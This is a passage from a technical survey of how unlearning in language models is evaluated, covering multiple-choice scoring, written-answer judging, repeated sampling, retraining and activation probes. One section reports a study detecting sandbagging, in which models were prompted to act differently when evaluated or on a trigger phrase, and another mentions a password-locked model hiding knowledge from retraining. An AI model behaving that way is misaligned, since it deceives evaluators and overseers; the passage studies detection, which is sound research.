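*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing the dangerous capabilities of language models, does allow for guessing. One part of it estimates knowledge of biology and chemistry using 3,773 four-option questions, which Jin and colleagues gave to twelve commercial models from four developers. None of these models had undergone unlearning. Only 304 of the questions concern specifically hazardous topics, and the rest test the science someone would need to know first.

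Twelve models are too few to estimate three parameters for every question. Jin and colleagues therefore use the three-parameter formula with the discrimination a fixed at 1 and the guessing parameter c fixed at 0.25. They calculate each question's difficulty from p, the share of the twelve models that answered it correctly:

b = ln( (1 − p) / (p − 0.25) )

This is the difficulty at which a model of ability zero has probability p of answering correctly. As p falls towards 0.25, the difficulty goes to infinity, and below 0.25 the formula has no solution. To keep questions with such low values of p in the calculation, Jin and colleagues set p to 0.251. When every model was right, they set p to 0.999.

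| Models with the right answer | Difficulty b |
|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | −6.6 (after the adjustment) |
| 11 of 12 | −2.1 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.7 |
| 4 of 12 | 2.1 |
| 3 of 12 or fewer | 6.6 (after the adjustment) |

A single model's answer can therefore move a question's estimated difficulty from 2.1 to 6.6. At 6.6, the formula gives a probability of about 99.5% that a right answer from a model of ability zero was a lucky guess, so the answer hardly affects the model's ability estimate. That may be correct, but if the three best-informed models answered from knowledge rather than by guessing, the method discards evidence of rare knowledge, and rare hazardous facts are the ones that developers most want to remove.

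The adjustment also affects the ends of the ability scale. All the unadjusted difficulties lie within a range of 4.2 units. In chemistry, the weakest model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is 5.3 units below the strongest, GPT-5.5, so at least one of them lies outside that range. The position of a model outside the range depends partly on the hand-picked values 0.251 and 0.999. When Jin and colleagues recalculated the difficulties with each model left out in turn, the order of the models hardly changed, which supports the ranking but not the distances between models.

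Plain accuracy ranks the models in nearly the same order as estimated ability, with a rank correlation of 0.986 in biology and 1.000 in chemistry. The main benefit of the ability scale in this study is that it gives a standard error for each estimate, between 0.09 and 0.16 units. Those standard errors assume the question difficulties are known, and they come from models that score far above chance. The lowest score in either subject is GPT-3.5-Turbo's 44.0% in chemistry, so the study provides no evidence on how well the method works for a model near the chance level of 25%.

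Marking unlearned models would also be a problem because FUSE counts empty and unreadable replies as wrong. In a separate part of the study, which pressures models to help with dangerous requests, three Claude Opus models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of turns. Jin and colleagues think a filter outside the model probably removed the replies. If a filter blocked exam questions in the same way, the missing replies would produce a low estimate of knowledge.

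### Odd patterns of answers

A pattern of right and wrong answers can be suspicious even when the total is ordinary. A pupil who fails easy questions and passes hard ones may have cheated or stopped paying attention. Psychometricians measure this with person-fit statistics. The best known, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the observed answers at the test-taker's estimated ability:

l = Σ [ x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P) ]

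where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the predicted probability of a right answer. Subtracting the expected value of l and dividing by its standard deviation gives l_z. A value near zero is normal, and a strongly negative one means that the pattern is improbable.

For example, suppose an exam has ten easy questions with P = 0.9 and ten hard ones with P = 0.1. One model gets nine easy questions and one hard question right, which gives an l_z of 0. Another model also gets ten right, but five are easy and five are hard, which gives an l_z of −6.0.

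In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether l_z can expose sandbagging, in which a model changes its behaviour because it is being evaluated. They fitted the two-parameter model to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They then gave models 196 harmful requests from one of these benchmarks, HarmBench, and told them to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. HarmBench counts a refusal as a right answer, so the instruction raised scores. The experiment therefore tested whether l_z can detect models acting safer than usual, rather than models hiding knowledge.

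The instruction applied to every request, to the type of request the model handled worst, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the l_z threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by l_z |
|---|---|
| Its weakest type of request | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
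| Every request | 11 of 31 (35%) |

A model that is more cautious everywhere gives a normal pattern of answers, like an ordinary model with a different ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore compared ability on a 40-question test with an earlier estimate for the same model. This comparison flagged 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious on every request. Together, the two tests detected 94% to 97% of runs in each group. The models were prompted to behave this way, and the researchers warn that models trained to do so could be harder to catch.

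### Person-fit and suppressed knowledge

If these results carry over to knowledge exams, l_z would miss a method that suppresses a whole subject evenly. Comparing the ability estimate with an earlier one would not help, because the estimate falls whether the method removed the knowledge or suppressed it.

Uneven suppression would be easier to notice. If a model scored 40% on WMDP but missed questions that most weak models answer correctly and got right ones that few strong models do, its l_z would be strongly negative. But real removal could produce the same pattern if the method worked best on widely repeated facts. A low l_z would therefore show that the unlearned model differs from an ordinary weak model, but not whether the missing facts are still in its weights.

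The l_z statistic loses its power at chance level. If a model's ability is so low that it has a 0.25 probability of answering each question correctly, the log-likelihood of its answers depends only on how many are right. A model that gets 318 of the 1,273 biology questions right would have an l_z very close to zero no matter which 318 they were. An examiner could instead compare the answers with those expected from the model's ability before unlearning. This would show which questions changed most, but other evidence would still be needed to tell whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed.

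## Testing without answer options

Examiners can also leave out the four options and grade the model's written answers. Chatbot users, including attackers, rarely supply candidate answers, so this format better reflects the risk developers want to reduce. Removing the options also brings the guessing parameter close to zero, which makes the test more precise for weak models.

Fan and colleagues argue for testing without answer options. Unlike a wrong multiple-choice answer, a written answer shows whether unlearning has damaged the model's ability to write coherent text.

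### Ways of marking written answers

The marking rule that needs the least computation counts shared words. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer, allowing gaps. If the reference for the meringue question is "beaten egg white", the wrong answer "beaten egg yolk" shares two of its three words, and the right answer "air whisked into the albumen" shares none. Comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, handles synonyms better but may still rate "yolk" as similar to "white".

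Entailment scoring uses a second model, trained to classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The entailment score is the share of questions on which the written answer implies the reference answer. A general chatbot can also grade the answers. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) grades written answers to WMDP questions this way, on a scale from 1 to 3, because an answer about hazardous biology can reveal part of the knowledge.

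In a cloze test, the model completes a sentence such as "A meringue gets its volume from beaten egg ...". The examiner grades the words the model produces or measures the probability it gives to the correct ones. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books used such tests. A cloze test contains no request for the model to refuse, which helps after refusal training. But it tests only one wording, and the opening words may help the model guess the rest, as "egg" does in this example.

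### Twelve methods marked by three judges

Fan and colleagues unlearned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of their twelve methods, using text on biosecurity as the forget set. They then asked each unlearned model for written answers to WMDP questions. They put two sample answers before each question so that badly formatted replies would not lower the score. A small entailment model, a larger one and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

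| Family | Method | Small entailment model | Large entailment model | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent and NPO | GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| | NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| | SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | NPO+SAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | NPO+IRM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Disrupted activations | RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
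| | RR | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| | RMU+LAT | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| | TAR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rejection | ELM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| | DPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| | IDK+AP | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Apart from ties, all three judges ranked the methods in the same order, but they agreed less on the share of answers to accept. GPT-4o-mini accepted 62% of the original model's answers and the small entailment model accepted 70%, so the two disagreed on at least about 8% of the questions. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that judges can agree and still be wrong.

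Models unlearned with NPO and RMU have almost the same multiple-choice accuracy. In an experiment on model compression, Fan and colleagues report 28% for the uncompressed NPO model and 27% for the uncompressed RMU model. Yet the small entailment model accepted 2% of the NPO model's written answers and 16% of the RMU model's. The models' option scores suggest that this is because the stray tokens that outrank all four answer letters after NPO also fill the written answers with nonsense, while the RMU model still writes sentences.

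The RMU result appears to contradict the argument that recognising an answer is easier than producing it. An accuracy of 27% is 0.03 after correcting for chance, so on that argument the model should write correct answers to about 3% of the questions, but the judges accepted 12% to 17%. The same happened with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy after RMU was 32%, or 0.09 after correction, and whose entailment score was 0.34.

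This evidence is weaker than it looks. In the one example that Fan and colleagues print, the original model's written answer begins with "B", the letter of the right option, which suggests that the prompt still listed the options. If it did, a model that copied an option at random would have an entailment score of about 0.25. RMU's 0.16 on Llama would then not indicate knowledge, and 0.34 on Qwen would fall to 0.12 after correction for chance, close to the multiple-choice figure.

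The scores of zero are also hard to interpret because some of these methods damage a model's ability to write answers on any subject, so it may fail to write about viruses even if it still has the knowledge. After NPO, Qwen2.5-14B solved none of the school arithmetic word problems in GSM8K, while the RMU version solved 90%. The two versions scored 72% and 76% on MMLU, so a multiple-choice test of general ability would have missed almost all of the damage.

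Rejection methods usually do badly on multiple-choice tests of forgetting, but their results on written answers vary widely. Fan and colleagues describe DPO, which trains the model to prefer refusals to its old answers, as the best of the three on written answers, but in their table, IDK+AP, which trains the model directly to reply "I don't know", scores much lower. Whichever method did better, its result may reflect how often the model refuses more than how much it has forgotten.

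### Refusing more and knowing as much

A method can also stop a model from writing answers while hardly affecting its choice among options. The clearest example is the method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026), which applies gradient ascent to passages about cyber attacks. Before training, it finds the activation directions that the model uses most for harmless questions on neighbouring subjects, and it blocks weight changes that would act along them.

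Ronchetti tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 519 hazardous requests and on all 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with hazardous requests | 17.92% | 1.54% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy, WMDP cybersecurity | 49.32% | 48.01% |

The number of requests the model complied with fell from 93 to 8, or by 91.4%, while it lost only 26 right answers on WMDP. In a second measurement in the same paper, compliance fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, or by 83%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and does not erase the facts.

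Two further results support that reading. SmolLM3-3B complied with about 99% of the hazardous requests before the training and nearly all of them afterwards. The training apparently strengthens an existing tendency to refuse and has little effect on a model without one. And when Ronchetti placed one harmless question and answer before each request, the unlearned Qwen model's compliance rate rose from 1.54% to 15.80%.

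The comparison is limited because the compliance score records whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct, and the requests are not reworded WMDP questions. The results therefore don't show whether the model would refuse to write a particular fact that it can still recognise. But a developer who looked only at open requests would have seen near-total success.

Ronchetti adds that an attacker who has narrowed a problem to a few possible answers could use the model to choose among them. The ability to recognise right answers is therefore hazardous in itself, which is a reason to keep multiple-choice questions even if written answers are closer to ordinary use.

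### Sampling many answers

Most tests of written answers record one answer per question, using greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually sample at random from the probable tokens, so they can give different answers to the same question. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of samples and a particular wrong answer in 40%, greedy decoding could miss the right answer every time.

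Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers:

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, ..., S_k) ]

where S is the mark for one answer, between 0 and 1. If the mark is simply right or wrong and each answer has a probability p of being right, leak@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A fact that appears in 1% of answers then appears at least once in 64 answers with a probability of 47%.

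Taking the best of a single batch of 64 gives a noisy estimate. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number of answers, n, and count the number c that reveal the fact. The probability that a random selection of k from those n contains at least one revealing answer is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 200 answers reveal the fact, the estimate for k = 64 is 54%.

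In tests on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE (a benchmark that includes news articles), leak@k rose sharply in almost every setting as the number of samples grew. The unlearning methods ranked mostly the same as under greedy decoding. A single greedy answer may therefore be good enough for comparing methods, but it overstates how much knowledge any of them has removed.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also examined how a supposedly unlearned answer can reappear. Greedy decoding avoids the answer's first token, but random sampling occasionally picks it. The probabilities of the tokens that follow then rise steeply, and the model completes the answer. This suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, since a model that had never learned the passage would be unlikely to assign high probability to its continuation. It also supports using cloze questions, which supply the opening words.

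Sampling many answers, however, makes lucky guesses possible again. One MUSE question asks which number will replace 666 on a bus route to the Polish town of Hel (669). Three unlearned models wrote irrelevant text under greedy decoding, but each gave 669 at least once in 64 samples. So did a model retrained without the articles. A number close to 666 is an easy guess, especially in 64 attempts. A high leak@k is evidence of residual knowledge only if it clearly exceeds the figure for a model that never saw the material.

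The danger also depends on whether an attacker can tell the right answer from the 63 others. Someone writing an exploit can run each version of the code and keep the one that works. But a person following a laboratory procedure would have to test each version with real materials, so one correct answer among many wrong ones is much less useful to them.

In the same paper, Reisizadeh and colleagues propose an unlearning method, RULE, that samples answers during training and adds the most revealing ones to the forget set. On TOFU it kept leak@k close to zero for up to 128 samples. As with DF-MCQ, a test the method did not train against would be better evidence.

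### Questions about connected facts

A model may fail to state a fact and still supply other facts that imply it. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

They tested for this with a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is a fact joining two things. They chose 200 facts that each model knew from YAGO3-10, which holds over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia and related sources. After unlearning, they asked the model about the links around each forgotten fact, following chains of up to three links. The model could answer only "yes", "no" or "unknown". They kept a link if the model said yes and the entropy of its probabilities for the three replies was at most 1 bit. Another language model, o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly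 the kept links imply the forgotten fact.

Their effectiveness score is the average of

(rating before − rating after) / rating before.

Effectiveness is 1 if nothing remains from which the fact could be inferred and 0 if unlearning changed nothing. Wei and colleagues also calculated it from the direct question alone. They tested five unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with two ways of updating the weights and two formats for the forget set. In all forty combinations, effectiveness was lower when the judge could use the connected facts.

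Four of the Llama results show how much the format of the forget set matters. The "neighbours unchanged" column gives the share of nearby, unrelated facts for which the model gave the same reply as before.

| Method | Forget set | Direct question | Connected facts | Neighbours unchanged | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Sentences | 0.157 | 0.076 | 95.1% | 63.0% |
| Gradient ascent | Test-style questions | 0.796 | 0.622 | 26.2% | 63.3% |
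| NPO, small add-on weights | Sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% | 63.2% |
| NPO, small add-on weights | Test-style questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% | 63.3% |

Gradient ascent looks five times as effective on the direct question when the forget set uses the format of the test. Much of that gain is probably a change in how the model replies to such questions, since its replies about three-quarters of the unrelated neighbours also changed. This change did not show up in the model's MMLU score, which equalled the original model's 63.3%. Such a change is a less likely explanation for the NPO results, because the NPO model kept most of its other replies.

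The connected facts do not show that the model still knows the forgotten one. In one case, Llama became unsure whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still knew that the firm is known for its link with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and o4-mini inferred from these facts that the firm created the building. A model that had never learned who designed the building could have supplied the same two facts. The test therefore measures whether an outsider can recover the information, which matters for security, but not whether unlearning removed it from the model.

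The test also depends on the model's yes-or-no answers reflecting its knowledge. The WHP+ model that Sun and colleagues studied answered yes to every statement about its targets, with an entropy equivalent to 0.6 or 0.7 bits. Such answers would pass the 1-bit filter and add many false links to the graph.

Wei and colleagues checked the judge by comparing its ratings on 50 facts with those of three doctoral students, and found a strong correlation. When the judge rated a fact higher than the students did, the graph often had 50 to 100 links and the students had missed some of the paths through it. When its rating was lower, it had usually missed a step in a longer chain.

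The method would be hard to apply to hazardous biology. The examiners would need a detailed map of how dangerous facts connect, and publishing that map would be dangerous. Many of the connected facts would be ordinary biology that the developer wants the model to keep.

### Refusals, nonsense and judges' errors

Under any of these marking rules, an answer the judge rejects counts as forgetting, but such answers can differ widely. Gu and colleagues asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. The RMU model invented a fluent description of the drug, and the NPO model repeated the same tokens. IDK+AP often makes a model say it doesn't know, although its multiple-choice accuracy on the same material remains high.

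A fluent error is the hardest of these to mark. A judge that responds to the right vocabulary may mark it correct. The answer may also be correct except for one detail. An entailment model would reject such an answer outright, though an expert could correct the detail and use the rest.

Judges' mistakes matter most when scores are low. Suppose that a judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones. If the model really answers a share t of the questions correctly, its expected score is

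s = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f.

A model that knows nothing scores f, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, so f sets a floor much as the guessing parameter does in a multiple-choice test. If the judge also rejects a share m of right answers, a model with an observed score of s has a true score t = (s − f)/(1 − m − f). For example, if a model scores 0.16 and the judge rejects 10% of right answers, the model really answers about 13% of the questions correctly when the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers, but only about 1% when it accepts 15%. Examiners can estimate both error rates by having specialists mark a sample of the answers. Fan and colleagues list the lack of human marking as one limitation of their study.

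Much of the remaining ambiguity comes from reporting a single number, so it also helps to count refusals and unreadable answers separately. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions, writes nonsense on 20 and gets 8 of the other 20 right. Its overall score is 8%, but 40% of its readable answers are correct. The model could therefore know many of the answers it refused to give, though not necessarily 40% of them, since it may have attempted the questions it knew best.

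Gu and colleagues propose asking the model again after it refuses. They compared RMU alone, RMU followed by "I don't know" training, and their own method, ReVa. ReVa moves the model's activations on hazardous text towards those it has when it refuses. They also applied ReVa after BLUR, another method that disrupts activations.

| Model | Refused the first time | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
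| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

If a model refuses at first but answers on the second request, its refusal is poor evidence of ignorance, though the second answer may still be wrong. Consistent refusal doesn't prove ignorance either, because a model can keep refusing to share what it knows. Gu and colleagues therefore call stable refusal necessary but not sufficient.

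Coherence needs a separate test, and school arithmetic is too distant from the forget set to be the only one. Written answers to harmless questions in virology or network security would be more informative, because a model that answers them with nonsense has probably lost more than the target knowledge.

Asking the same questions with and without answer options would also help. If a model picks the right option but writes nothing useful, the examiner should suspect refusal or damaged writing ability. If it writes the right answer but picks the wrong letter, unlearning has probably disrupted its handling of the multiple-choice format. Questions that the model fails both ways remain ambiguous, because a method that garbles the model's processing of a hazardous question can spoil both answers.

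## Evidence from retraining and from internal states

When an unlearned model fails a question both with and without answer options, retraining it can help show why. A model that has lost a fact should need to be trained on it again before it can answer, while a model that suppresses the fact may start answering after a little training on something else. On this view, a method has removed knowledge only if the knowledge cannot be readily recovered.

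Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turn the idea into a definition. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. If unlearning has removed it, the model's weights should be the same as they would be if the right answer were 1949, apart from the randomness of training. Formally,

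I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Nobody can check it directly either, because that would mean training the model again in a world where the answer was different.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

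Deeb and Roger's relearning test approximates the definition. The developer unlearns a set of unrelated facts, then the examiner retrains the model on four-fifths of them and tests it on the rest. If the facts are independent, the retraining teaches the model nothing about the rest, so a large rise in the score must come from knowledge that remained in the weights after unlearning.

They ran the test on Llama-3-8B with three kinds of fact from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, facts needed to answer MMLU questions, and facts needed to answer WMDP questions. They cut WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 with as little overlap as possible, because many of the originals overlap or test a skill rather than a fact. Each run tested 157 questions. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used four-option questions, because a method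 should remove a fact regardless of the form it appears in.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, which were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. For each method, they divided the unlearned model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining. This recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three kinds of fact, as long as the method had preserved most of the model's other abilities.

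The 88% recovery rate overstates recovery somewhat because it uses raw accuracy. If the original model scored 60%, the unlearned model would score 52.8% after retraining, but blind guessing would score 25%, which is already a recovery rate of 42%. Corrected for chance, the unlearned model would have recovered 79% of the knowledge. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material to keep fell to 25%, the score on the forgotten years was still high after retraining. Linear probes had found little in RMU models, so retraining evidently detects knowledge that such probes miss.

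The results differed for facts the model had learned only recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented names with random years of birth, then unlearned them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. In an earlier version of the paper, retraining brought these facts back, but the list contained some names twice with different birthdays, and the result changed once the duplicates were gone. The test therefore depends heavily on how carefully the examiner prepares the facts.

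A model that does not recover its score after retraining may also still have the knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not release the others. To see how serious this problem was, Deeb and Roger built a model known to contain hidden birthdays. They trained the first half of its layers on the birthdays, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, while training the model to retain other people's birthdays. Its score on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. This is reassuring, but the hiding was artificial. A comment under Roger (2024), *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, describes a worse case, in which a model resists retraining and gives the information only to someone who knows a password, so the relearning test would not detect the knowledge.

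### Later results on WMDP

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used the same test on newer methods. RMU combined with CIR, a technique meant to make unlearning harder to reverse, lowered accuracy on cybersecurity questions to 28.0%, but retraining on other cybersecurity facts raised it to 50.5%. On biology questions, the best new method lowered accuracy to 22.8%, and retraining raised it only to 26.4%.

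Most examiners would have called both models near chance before retraining, so a low initial score can precede very different amounts of recovery. The subjects differ, so these figures are not a ranking of the methods.

The biology result is promising, though the test is small. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) used 112 held-out biology questions from the same source. If the later test had about as many, its standard error was around four percentage points, so a model that could still answer several per cent of the questions without guessing could easily score 26.4%.

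### Savings in relearning

Psychologists have measured memory through relearning since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus published his experiments on lists of nonsense syllables. He timed how long he needed to learn a list and how long he needed to learn it again later. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write the share of time saved as

Q = (L − Lₜ) / L

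where L is the first learning time and Lₜ the relearning time. Q is 1 if the list is still fully known and 0 if relearning takes as long as learning did. After 24 hours, Ebbinghaus's savings were 0.34. Murre and Chessa prove that, if memory strength grows in proportion to study time, savings do not depend on how well the person learned the list in the first place. Measures based on recall lack this property.

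*Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the idea to neural networks. It tests for savings in speech models that have switched from one language to another by counting the training steps they need to regain a set accuracy in the first language. It then swaps layers between models to help locate the source of the relearning advantage.

For an unlearned language model, L can be the amount of training needed to teach the knowledge to a model that never had it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) makes this comparison for ordinary biology, using models trained on Wikipedia. Some were trained without the biology articles, and another was trained with them and then underwent RMU. All were then trained on biology text until they predicted it as well as a baseline model.

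| Model | Steps to reach the baseline | Savings compared with strict filtering |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 0.86 |
| Weak filtering of biology text | 325 | 0.07 |
| Strict filtering of biology text | 350 | 0 |
| SGTM | 350 | 0 |

By this measure, RMU left most of the biology knowledge in place. SGTM, which confines that knowledge to certain weights during training so that developers can delete those weights afterwards, did as well as strict filtering. A method can therefore pass the test, which answers the objection that any network would relearn quickly regardless of how it was trained.

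The size of the savings depends on the comparison model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also compared RMU with filtering, using models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the RMU model needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than a model trained on data with whole documents filtered out (savings of 0.33), and 13 times fewer than a model trained on data with individual tokens removed (savings of 0.92). Filtering whole documents probably misses some of the material, so the first comparison model may have learned some of it.

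Psychologists have known about the weaknesses of savings for decades. Murre and Chessa mention that people get faster partly because they get used to the procedure, so Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before he began. Retraining may likewise improve a language model's score by adapting it to the exam. Measuring savings also means relearning the original material, as *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* points out, so the test itself puts the knowledge back. Deeb and Roger avoid this by testing on facts that were not part of the retraining, but their test still changes the model and may teach it something.

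### The objection that retraining teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that relearning tests can teach a model the information they are meant to detect. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 invented authors in TOFU, then trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions outside the training set, although its earlier training could not have included any information about these authors.

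Clues in the questions are the likely cause. If the right options tend to be longer or more flattering to the author than the wrong ones, a model can learn to pick them without knowing anything about the author. With ten questions on each author, a random split would also put questions about the same author on both sides, so the answer to one could help with another. An examiner who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would wrongly conclude that the model had kept the facts.

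Feng and colleagues also unlearned one model using multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and another using ordinary text, then retrained each in both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. Accuracy often returned to its original level when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the options' wording, especially after NPO. They are also concerned that optimised prompts may be long enough to contain some of the answers.

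The two findings about format mainly weaken negative results, because a model that recovers nothing may have been retrained on the wrong kind of text or scored by the wrong rule. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) supports this. It found that recovery depended much more on whether the retraining sentences resembled the forgotten text than on whether they resembled the test questions. The format findings weaken positive results less, because choosing the right letter on hundreds of unrelated questions still requires information from somewhere, even if the model cannot produce it in another format.

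The retraining texts also contain too little information to explain the largest recoveries. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Brief training on a few permitted texts raised it back to 62.4%. On 1,273 questions, that is about 414 more correct answers, which a few harmless texts could not have supplied.

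A commenter on Roger's post raised a subtler version of the objection. Cutting all knowledge of Harry Potter out of a model might leave a hole of exactly the right shape, so that a little training on the subject could restore that knowledge. Roger answered that a hole that fills so easily would also be useful to an attacker. Deeb and Roger's definition leads to the same conclusion, because the weights still contain the information if the shape of the hole reveals what used to be there.

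### Retraining a reference model in the same way

The best reply to Feng and colleagues is to put a reference model, trained without the target material, through the same retraining. Whatever it gains must come from the retraining, so the examiner should count only the excess:

excess = unlearned model's score after retraining − reference model's score after retraining

Suppose retraining raises an unlearned model's score from 26% to 50%, and raises the score of a reference model that never had the knowledge from 25% to 33%. Then only the 17 points above 33% are evidence of residual knowledge. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and that all claims of unlearning should rest on an explicit reference model in this way.

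Deeb and Roger ran this control only for the invented birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining on the others in the set. That was the best of several attempts, so luck may explain much of the gap above the 25% expected from guessing. They had no such model for WMDP, so they relied on removing similar questions. The objection therefore still applies to their WMDP result in principle, although the recovery was probably too large for clues to explain.

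On TOFU, where reference models exist, retraining improves unlearned models much more than it improves the reference model. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) briefly retrained both kinds of model on the forgotten material. They compared the gains with a score that equals 1 when both models improve equally and approaches 0 as the difference grows. When gains were measured by words shared with the right answer, the score averaged 0.20, which is what it would be if the unlearned model had gained about nine times as much as the reference model.

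### Right letters with wrong reasons

Even an excess in multiple-choice accuracy may overstate what an attacker would get. A small study posted on an online forum in 2026 trained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school arithmetic. The RMU version's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original model.

After retraining on arithmetic problems, a version unlearned with gradient ascent rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. The author suggests that the retraining repaired a broken model rather than revived particular knowledge. Either way, the biology must still have been in the weights, because arithmetic problems contain no virology, though any working model could answer some of the questions from clues.

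The author also read what the models wrote, mainly in a second experiment that edited the activations of two models instead of retraining them. Among answers that changed from wrong to right, the reasoning supported the chosen option in 40% of cases for one model and 47% for the other. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted itself, made no sense or offered no support for the answer.

Some of the failures are to be expected. The first model's accuracy rose from 28.0% to 53.9%. If it either knew an answer or guessed afresh each time, about three in ten of the newly correct answers would be lucky guesses. Both models' reasoning was also weak in general, supporting the answer only 63% and 60% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly all along. Recovered answers therefore had sound reasoning less often than the models' other correct answers, but the gap is smaller than the 40%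 figure alone suggests. The samples were small, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on a larger scale.

### Reading answers from the middle layers

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and each test produces a model that may have regained dangerous knowledge. Several researchers have therefore looked for signs of residual knowledge in the unlearned model's activations, without retraining it. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a test called J-Access and check whether it predicts the effects of retraining.

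One test uses the invented authors in TOFU. It starts with questions that point to an author the model was meant to forget, without giving the author's name. It keeps only the questions for which the model does not write the name, because ordinary tests already catch the cases where it does. The examiner then checks whether the name is present in the activations of the middle and later layers.

Those activations are not in a form that converts directly into words. The model turns only its final activations into scores for each token, and the earlier layers may represent the same idea differently. J-Access uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change at an earlier layer affects a later one, averaged over ordinary text:

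J = E[ ∂h(later) / ∂h(earlier) ]

Here h stands for the activations. Multiplying the earlier activations by J estimates what they would become at the later layer. The model's usual output step then converts this estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A question counts as accessible if any part of the author's name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions.

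A model that never learned about the author will sometimes pass this check by chance, so Song and colleagues rescale the share of accessible questions:

J-Access = (unlearned − reference) / (original − reference)

For example, if the name is accessible on 60% of the questions in the original model, 10% in the reference model and 45% in the unlearned model, J-Access is 0.70. The score is 0 when the unlearned model has the same access as the reference model, and 1 when it has the same access as the original model.

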